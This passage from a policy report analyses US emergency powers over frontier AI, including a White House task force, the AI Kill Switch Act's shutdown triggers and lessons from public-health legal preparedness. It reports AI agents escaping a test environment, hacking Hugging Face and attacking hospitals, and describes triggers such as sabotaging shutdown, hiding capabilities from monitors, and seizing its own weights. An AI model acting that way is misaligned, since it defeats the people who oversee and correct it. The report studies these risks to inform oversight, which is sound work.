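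Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group. He was a federal prosecutor in New York and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives the fullest account of the charter, but it relies on other media reports because the White House had released little detail. It names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a member. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part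 from outside the government.

The group has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or 12 February if it began on 15 October, when the group reportedly adopted its charter.

Clayton's group has many subjects to cover in that time, reportedly including risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, as well as biosecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards.

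The instruction most relevant to existing powers concerns AI-related breaches and hacks. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters, the group is expected to examine how companies and agencies now report these incidents and to consider how the government could respond better "using existing authorities".

### How far the task force is compiling an inventory

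An official could take that phrase to mean a few pages on which agency should respond when a developer reports a break-in. The official could also read it more fully, as a requirement to list the orders each agency could give, what would trigger each order and who must sign it. The reported charter does not require this fuller list.

The group is better placed to produce an inventory of existing powers than the agencies were in 2020, when most never published a response to the budget office's template. It has one leader, a deadline and an audience in the White House, and its members run several of the agencies that hold the relevant powers. The table matches powers that officials used, threatened to use or could have used in 2026 with the people whom press accounts place in the group.

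| Power | Main holder | Holder's representative in the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letters | Commerce Department | None named |
| Priority orders under the Defense Production Act | Pentagon, Commerce and other agencies | Hegseth and Michael, for the Pentagon |
| Supply-chain risk designations | Pentagon and other agency heads | Hegseth and Michael |
| Demands for information under the FTC Act | FTC | Ferguson |
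| Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Treasury | Bessent |
| Prosecution and search warrants | Justice Department | None named, but the group is to coordinate with the department |
| Emergency orders to protect the electricity grid | Energy Department | None named |

The Commerce Department's absence from the published lists is surprising, because it sent the only order of 2026 known to have taken a frontier model off the market, and it runs CAISI. The lists may be incomplete, and Clayton can consult any department he likes. But if Commerce is not a member, the group might describe the government's most effective power over a release without hearing from the officials who used it.

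The group's findings may not become public. It reports to Trump and Wiles, and no published account mentions a duty to release them. The administration has already withheld the August framework. If it withholds the group's report too, officials would learn which powers they hold, while Congress and the companies would have to guess. That would resemble the situation before the Senate's 1973 catalogue.

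Officials have so far discussed their powers case by case. Hegseth named the Defense Production Act in his dispute with Anthropic, and Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department pointed to export controls. Clayton has taken a milder line, saying he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue and pointing to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Those agencies can talk to companies productively partly because Congress lets them examine the companies' books and punish violations. No federal agency has comparable standing powers over AI developers.

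### Whether existing law is enough

Trump considers existing civil and criminal law enough. Section 4 of his June order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and names three statutes, on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing" for the companies. On 29 September, six of them signed a one-page accord with him, promising internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

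This position has some merit. A person who uses an AI agent to rob a bank commits the same crime as one who does it by hand, so prosecutors need no new statute. On the civil side, private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and federal regulators are investigating alleged harms more and more aggressively, according to Crowell & Moring. Some plaintiffs have sued AI companies under antitrust law for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards, which could expose them to more such suits unless officials approve the arrangement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

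Section 4 is weak because it addresses people who use AI to commit crimes, while the incidents that alarmed Congress in the summer involved agents that did things nobody had told them to do. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent in such cases. A civil suit can compensate a victim without proof of a crime, but usually long after the damage.

Two House Democrats have criticised the task force along these lines. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy backed by authority from Congress, Hindustan Times reports. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey asked whether it would produce concrete protections or be a public-relations exercise.

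The group cannot impose binding duties, though the administration could answer that it may yet recommend them, since its charter includes the question of compulsory breach reports. A president who tried to impose such duties under section 705 of the Defense Production Act would face the same objection Biden faced. Trahan is right that a lasting duty would need a statute. She has co-sponsored such a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk management and independent evaluation of frontier models.

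ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It calls for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing a model. The Center for American Progress asks for something similar: a temporary power with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Both groups think the government should be able to control releases, though they dislike how Trump's officials have done it.

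### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, is the bill that comes closest to creating such a power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its experimental models had left a test environment and hacked into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act would require developers to build and keep the ability to shut down their own models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, but the government would have no switch of its own.

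#### Who and what the bill covers

The details below come from Lieu's print of 13 July, ten days before he introduced the bill. The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Because cloud prices tend to fall, the $100 million threshold would exempt larger and larger training runs over time. The bill therefore requires the department to update both definitions every year.

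The trigger is a "covered incident", which can be any of four things outside structured testing:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

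Only the second requires harm. Read literally, the fourth would cover a customer-service agent that pursued a trivial goal of its own. The main protection against overuse is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the trigger in the bill's text is narrower, because the secretary may act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". The secretary could not act against a newly released model that testers thought dangerous but that had not yet caused an incident. The bill would therefore not have authorised the June order against Fable.

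#### How an order would work

The secretary would act through the director of CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An order could require the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the model from answering or shut it down. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where possible and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify this, with a site visit if necessary, and the secretary would report to Congress.

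A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If five days passed without an answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. An order, like the letter to Anthropic, would have no end date unless the secretary set one.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. A company that only just met the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the penalty would be serious. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

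Companies would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. That is much better than the 83 days Australia waited to hear from OpenAI, but too slow to help officials stop an attack in progress.

#### The gap it would fill

The power would be most useful where a warrant or an injunction might fail because nobody intended the harm, since the second and fourth triggers apply when a system does something unintended. If the agents attacking hospitals from the Texas data centre ran on a model hosted on its developer's own computers, the department could order the developer to cut them off within hours, without identifying a criminal.

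It would help much less if the customer downloaded a model's weights and ran them on rented servers. The customer would be unlikely to earn $500 million from the model, and the data centre's owner would probably not count as operating it, which would leave no covered company to receive the order.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could answer the first point, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent inside another company's systems has left that environment. The second point is harder to answer, because the bill covers only companies that offer the system to others. The department could perhaps widen the definition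 of a covered company in its annual update.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law immediately to deal with an intrusion, and expects them to misuse it. He also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is fair, because a secretary who must consult two other officials and establish what happened may well act after the developer already has. It has less force when the developer refuses to act, which is the only case in which officials need an order.

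On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. If it does not pass, he will be in a stronger position to try again, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the chamber from January.

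## Turning a list of powers into a plan for an emergency

If Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security will be able to order a developer to shut down a model. Someone will still have to decide whether the evidence justifies the order, write it and know whom to call at the company. Most of the existing powers over AI need the same preparation before an official could use them within hours. American health officials prepared their own emergency powers in this way after 2001, and later emergencies tested some of that preparation.

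### Public health law after 2001

In the United States, the states hold most of the power to quarantine people and seize property during an epidemic. State officials re-examined these powers after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, according to *The Model Emergency Health Powers Act* (2002), an article from the University of Washington's school of public health. The article describes some states' laws as insufficient. Legislatures had written them over decades, often for one disease at a time, so a health officer might have clear power to isolate a tuberculosis patient but doubtful power over someone exposed to smallpox.

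The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paid for a model law that states could adopt, according to the ACLU's *Q&A On the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*. Lawrence Gostin, a law professor at Georgetown University, led the drafting, and his team circulated versions in October and December 2001. In a covering letter, the Center for Law and the Public's Health (2001), which Gostin directed, said it wanted to clarify officials' powers to monitor health threats and manage property, among other things.

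The center's *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001) lets a governor declare an emergency when, for example, bioterrorism or a new disease is likely to kill or disable many people. The declaration lapses after 30 days unless the governor renews it. During the emergency, health officials may take over medical facilities and supplies, destroy contaminated property and quarantine people. A quarantine order must identify the people or groups it covers, the place, the starting time and the suspected disease. If waiting for a judge would be dangerous, officials can issue the order without one, but they must ask a court within ten days to continue it. A state that adopted the text would know in advance who could act, what would trigger the powers, how long they would last and how a person could object.

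Critics thought the act gave officials too much power. Blevins (2002) called it an assault on civil liberties in *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation. George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, argued that people in an epidemic usually want treatment, so officials seldom need force and may scare patients away by threatening it. The drafters answered that compulsion had long been part of public health law, as with vaccination for schoolchildren, and that their text protected individuals better than most existing state laws on infectious disease did.

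By October 2002, legislators in 36 states had introduced bills based on the act, according to *Political Authority in a Bioterror Emergency*. By mid-2006, the act's drafters counted 38 states and the District of Columbia as having passed laws containing its provisions or similar ones. Many states adopted only the parts they wanted.

The CDC also trained people to use the laws. Its lawyers described legal preparedness as having four parts: the laws, officials competent to apply them, coordination between agencies and jurisdictions, and access to good legal information. In one CDC course, police and health investigators worked through a simulated attack together. Several states wrote template quarantine orders and handbooks for judges who might never have seen a quarantine case.

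Large exercises revealed problems that reading the statutes alone might not. In May 2003, federal, state and local officials simulated a release of plague around Chicago in an exercise called TOPOFF 2. Illinois asked for a presidential declaration of a major disaster, and the participants discovered that a biological attack did not clearly fit the definition of a disaster in the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster aid. A careful lawyer could have spotted this by reading the Act, but the exercise showed that the question would come up in the first days of a real attack, when a state needed money.

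### How the preparation held up

Louisiana passed a health emergency law in 2003 that drew on the model act. In September 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, its governor relied partly on that law to let doctors licensed in other states treat patients there. This use was modest, but preparation helps most in cases like this, where the need was obvious and few people objected.

Training had reached fewer people than its organisers hoped. A 2012 study by Peter Jacobson and colleagues used 144 interviews in nine states to compare the law with health and emergency officials' understanding of it. Most local officials relied on their own impression of the law, partly because they had no legal training and struggled to get clear advice. The researchers thought that a more accurate understanding of the law would probably improve emergency responses, but they did not measure whether it did.

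The federal health department had a more direct warning from Crimson Contagion, an influenza pandemic exercise it ran with twelve states and many federal agencies between January and August 2019. A draft report that October found that the statutes under which the department was supposed to lead the response were insufficient and often in conflict. Congress and the White House did not fix them before COVID-19 arrived. In March 2020 the White House moved leadership of the COVID-19 response to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

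Every state had declared an emergency by the middle of that month, so governors had the power to start, but they had more trouble keeping their orders in force. In May 2020 Wisconsin's highest court struck down the state's stay-at-home order, 4–3, because the health secretary had not issued it through the formal process for rules. In October Michigan's highest court held that the state's main emergency statute, from 1945, gave the governor too much of the legislature's power. By September 2021 legislators in at least 26 states had permanently weakened public health powers, by Kaiser Health News's count.

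The model act's drafters planned mainly for a sudden outbreak, and a 30-day declaration is a poor fit for a two-year pandemic. In 2023 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states, published another model act to clarify governors' powers in health emergencies. Officials preparing for AI emergencies should plan for an order that starts as a two-day measure and is still in force six months later.

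None of this evidence comes from a controlled test. States that adopted more of the model act may already have had better-funded health departments, and a state's death toll depends on much besides its statutes. The evidence supports the narrower claim that exercises and interviews reveal specific legal problems before an emergency occurs. Crimson Contagion shows that finding these problems does little good unless someone is responsible for fixing them.

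### What a list still needs

*Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the research organisation RAND, divides planning into five steps: survey the threats, set objectives, develop courses of action, draft the plan and evaluate the risks to it. Officials then have to distribute the plan, train with it, test it and keep it up to date. An inventory of powers helps mostly with developing the courses of action.

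For each power worth keeping, a lawyer can draft the order in advance, leaving blanks for the model, the facts and the company's legal name. The draft should include a narrow scope, an end date and instructions for preserving evidence, because an official writing in a hurry may forget them. The Commerce Department's hurried letter to Anthropic in June 2026 had neither a narrow scope nor an end date.

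The plan should also name the person who signs and at least two deputies. Someone should check that each of them holds the power, because a delegation to one office does not automatically cover an acting official in another. If a statute requires consultation or findings by several people, their staff need one another's phone numbers and a rule for what to do when someone cannot be reached.

Technical staff have to explain what an order would do before anyone signs it. They would need to know whether a developer can stop one customer's agents without disabling a hospital's software, and how to check afterwards that the agents have stopped. These people are hard to hire in an emergency. Governments also need contacts at developers, cloud companies and data centres, which are similarly hard to establish in an emergency. The companies need contacts in government too; OpenAI reported its Medicare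 breach to Australia through an inbox for public tip-offs.

The hardest item to write is the standard of evidence for the trigger. A statute may require an emergency or an unacceptable risk without specifying how sure the official must be. Maine's quarantine law, by contrast, required clear and convincing evidence that a restriction was necessary. In October 2014, the state tried to confine Kaci Hickox, a nurse who had treated Ebola patients in Sierra Leone. She had no symptoms, and a judge refused to confine her, though he let the state monitor her health.

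An AI plan could set comparable rules. It might require two teams to reproduce a dangerous result before officials restrict a model, or accept one team's result for an order that lasts only 48 hours. The plan would also need to say whether a developer sees the evidence and how soon it can respond. If officials settle these questions before they know which company is involved, they can more easily show later that they did not invent the standard to punish that company.

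### Orders drafted in secret

Presidents have had emergency orders drafted in advance since the Eisenhower administration, which began preparing for the aftermath of a nuclear attack. These presidential emergency action documents are proclamations, executive orders and messages to Congress that a president could sign immediately in a catastrophe. There were 56 of them according to Justice Department budget papers from the late 2010s, and the government has never published one.

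Outsiders know about these drafts only from related records. Older files describe drafts that would have imposed censorship, allowed officials to detain people they considered dangerous, and suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Records that the Brennan Center obtained from George W. Bush's presidential library in 2022 indicate that at least one later draft concerned the emergency powers in the Communications Act. The White House may therefore already have a draft order under the statute that some lawyers have tried to stretch to cover AI data centres.

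Drafting emergency orders in advance lets lawyers think calmly about legal limits. But when the drafts are secret, nobody outside the executive branch can correct the lawyers' mistakes. Courts cannot review an order that no president has signed, and Congress cannot amend a statute in response to a legal theory it has not seen. Federal law requires presidents to tell at least some members of Congress about covert operations, but no law requires them to disclose these drafts. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts proposed such a requirement in 2020, but Congress did not pass it.

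Some secrecy is reasonable. An enemy could exploit a document that revealed where officials would gather after an attack, or a list of the data centres that the government would disconnect first. But knowing the government's legal theory would hardly help an attacker. The government could publish its template orders for AI and their statutory basis while keeping the contact lists, sites and details of dangerous tests secret. If it thought even the templates were too sensitive to publish, it could show them to the congressional committees responsible for the statutes.

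### Proposals for AI emergencies

Most published work on AI emergencies covers detection and coordination more than law. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, a developer loses control of a system that is speeding up its own development. In the second, a foreign state steals a model's weights. In the third, users bypass a published model's safeguards to make biological weapons.

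Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government write plans with triggers, flowcharts and contact details, run regular drills, and decide which agency does what. In their loss-of-control scenario, officials would halt development, secure the weights and gather experts within 48 hours. They do not identify a statute under which anyone could order the halt. They leave the question of how officials could quickly shut down a data centre to future work, but warn that officials may need such powers before the emergency.

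Their evidence consists of the scenarios and comparisons with fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic planning. A scenario can reveal a missing step, as when a government employee receives an alarming report and doesn't know whom to tell, but not how often that would happen or whether a flowchart would prevent it.

RAND has gone further by observing people making decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise, run four times, in which a total of 50 players acted as senior national security officials. About a third were current or former government officials. They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, without knowing who was behind it. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading worldwide.

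Players in every session wanted to shut down the systems at risk, but they doubted that the government could do so selectively or knew how to arrange it with the companies. They also wanted a detailed plan written beforehand. Their preferred response depended heavily on who was responsible. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war, whereas rogue agents would have required rapid cooperation with China.

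The report on the exercises doesn't name any emergency statute, although the culprit's identity would affect which laws apply as much as it would affect the diplomacy. Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for example, require a foreign threat. Players listed some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Those steps are good candidates for draft orders, but the government has no clear power to isolate an American-owned data centre if the owner refuses and nobody intended the harm.

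A second RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when losing control of a system should trigger an emergency response. It points to warning signs that researchers have seen in advanced models, such as deception and self-preservation. It recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

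*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, comes closer to planning for mandatory measures. It recommends that the White House science office plan how it would make information-sharing and dangerous-capability tests mandatory if voluntary arrangements fail. It also notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left questions about legal authority unresolved. Gruetzemacher (2026) focuses on containing a system that already operates outside human control, and says that very little earlier work does so.

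China has put some of this into official documents. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the government classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. Such a guide lists steps for companies and officials to take but is not evidence that they could carry them out.

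### Building capacity without wider emergency powers

Charlie Bullock, who led the 2024 survey of powers over frontier AI, has since become warier of emergency powers. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict how, that some oversight will eventually be necessary and that competent institutions take years to build.

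They conclude that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, even on measures with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. They want reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security for weights and a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. A California bill of 2024, for example, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading models after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

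Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out any radical expansion of emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act. They use the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to show how the same powers can be either abused or needed. They think the government was abusing its powers in that dispute, but admit that in a real emergency it might need to exclude a company from supply chains or force it to change a model. They think some ways of handling this problem are better than others, but that none solves it.

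The essay supports its measures with historical examples and reasoning but doesn't test whether they work. It is also too quick to claim that they impose almost no burden. For example, it says the Biden administration's reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, but it leaves out the Commerce Department's follow-up questions, which would have taken much longer to answer.

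Experts have also expressed limited optimism about legal and policy measures. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports an early 2025 survey of 24 American specialists on 11 categories of these measures. The specialists gave informed opinions before the incidents of 2026, and some might now answer differently.

### Does preparation improve decisions?

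Preparation makes some decisions faster, as it did in Louisiana after Katrina, but it is less certain that it makes them better. Winter and Bullock expect a well-informed government to act less heavy-handedly in an emergency, which is plausible because an official with several draft orders can pick the narrowest. The RAND exercises cannot confirm this, because no group of players had a plan. RAND intends to give later groups a ready-made playbook and ask them to criticise it. It would learn more by giving the playbook to a random half of the groups and having lawyers judge the resulting orders without knowing which groups had it.

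One danger is false confidence. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries for epidemic preparedness, but the country went on to report more COVID-19 deaths than any other. Counting laws, laboratories and plans for such an index is easier than predicting how leaders will use them. AI planners have noticed the same weakness, and a report by The Future Society (2026) on a conference in Athens has a section headed "Response capacity exists on paper only". Supporters of planning can reply that exercises correct overconfidence, but exercises do this only if officials publish or at least track the failures. If a plan records when each order was last rehearsed and what went wrong, people are less likely to mistake it for readiness.

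Preparation may also tempt officials to act too soon. Winter and Bullock compare this to handing someone a hammer, but reply that elected bodies can supervise regulators and that reporting duties and testing are hard to abuse. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected in his newsletter Import AI that a determined government can use a power far more forcefully than its drafters imagined. His company had an obvious interest in the point, but a month later the Commerce Department did this when it used export law to block Fable. The CDC had similarly used a 1944 law about the spread of disease to halt evictions across much of the country in 2020. The Supreme Court ended that moratorium in August 2021.

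Those cases weaken both the objection and the worry that a public list invites abuse, because officials stretched the laws without any published plan to suggest it. A plan can restrain officials, because a court can compare their conduct with it. If the template requires two confirmed tests and an end date, and an order has neither, a judge will want to know why. But a president can ignore a plan that rests only on an executive order, so limits that must survive a hostile president have to be in a statute.

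One objection to preparation is that it delays new laws. Legislators may feel less urgency if they hear that agencies have a plan, and President Trump already maintains that existing civil and criminal law is enough. The Civitas Institute, a think tank, points out that Congress did not write the Defense Production Act and related emergency laws with the vetting of AI models in mind. If a plan relies on strained readings of such laws, the government could find them unusable and have no new law to use instead.

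In public health, by contrast, officials compared their powers with the threats they feared, and most states then changed their laws. The Senate's 1973 catalogue also led to legislation. In both cases, the people who studied the old laws also drafted a new one. An AI planning team could do the same by attaching a draft clause to every order it wants but can find no law to support.
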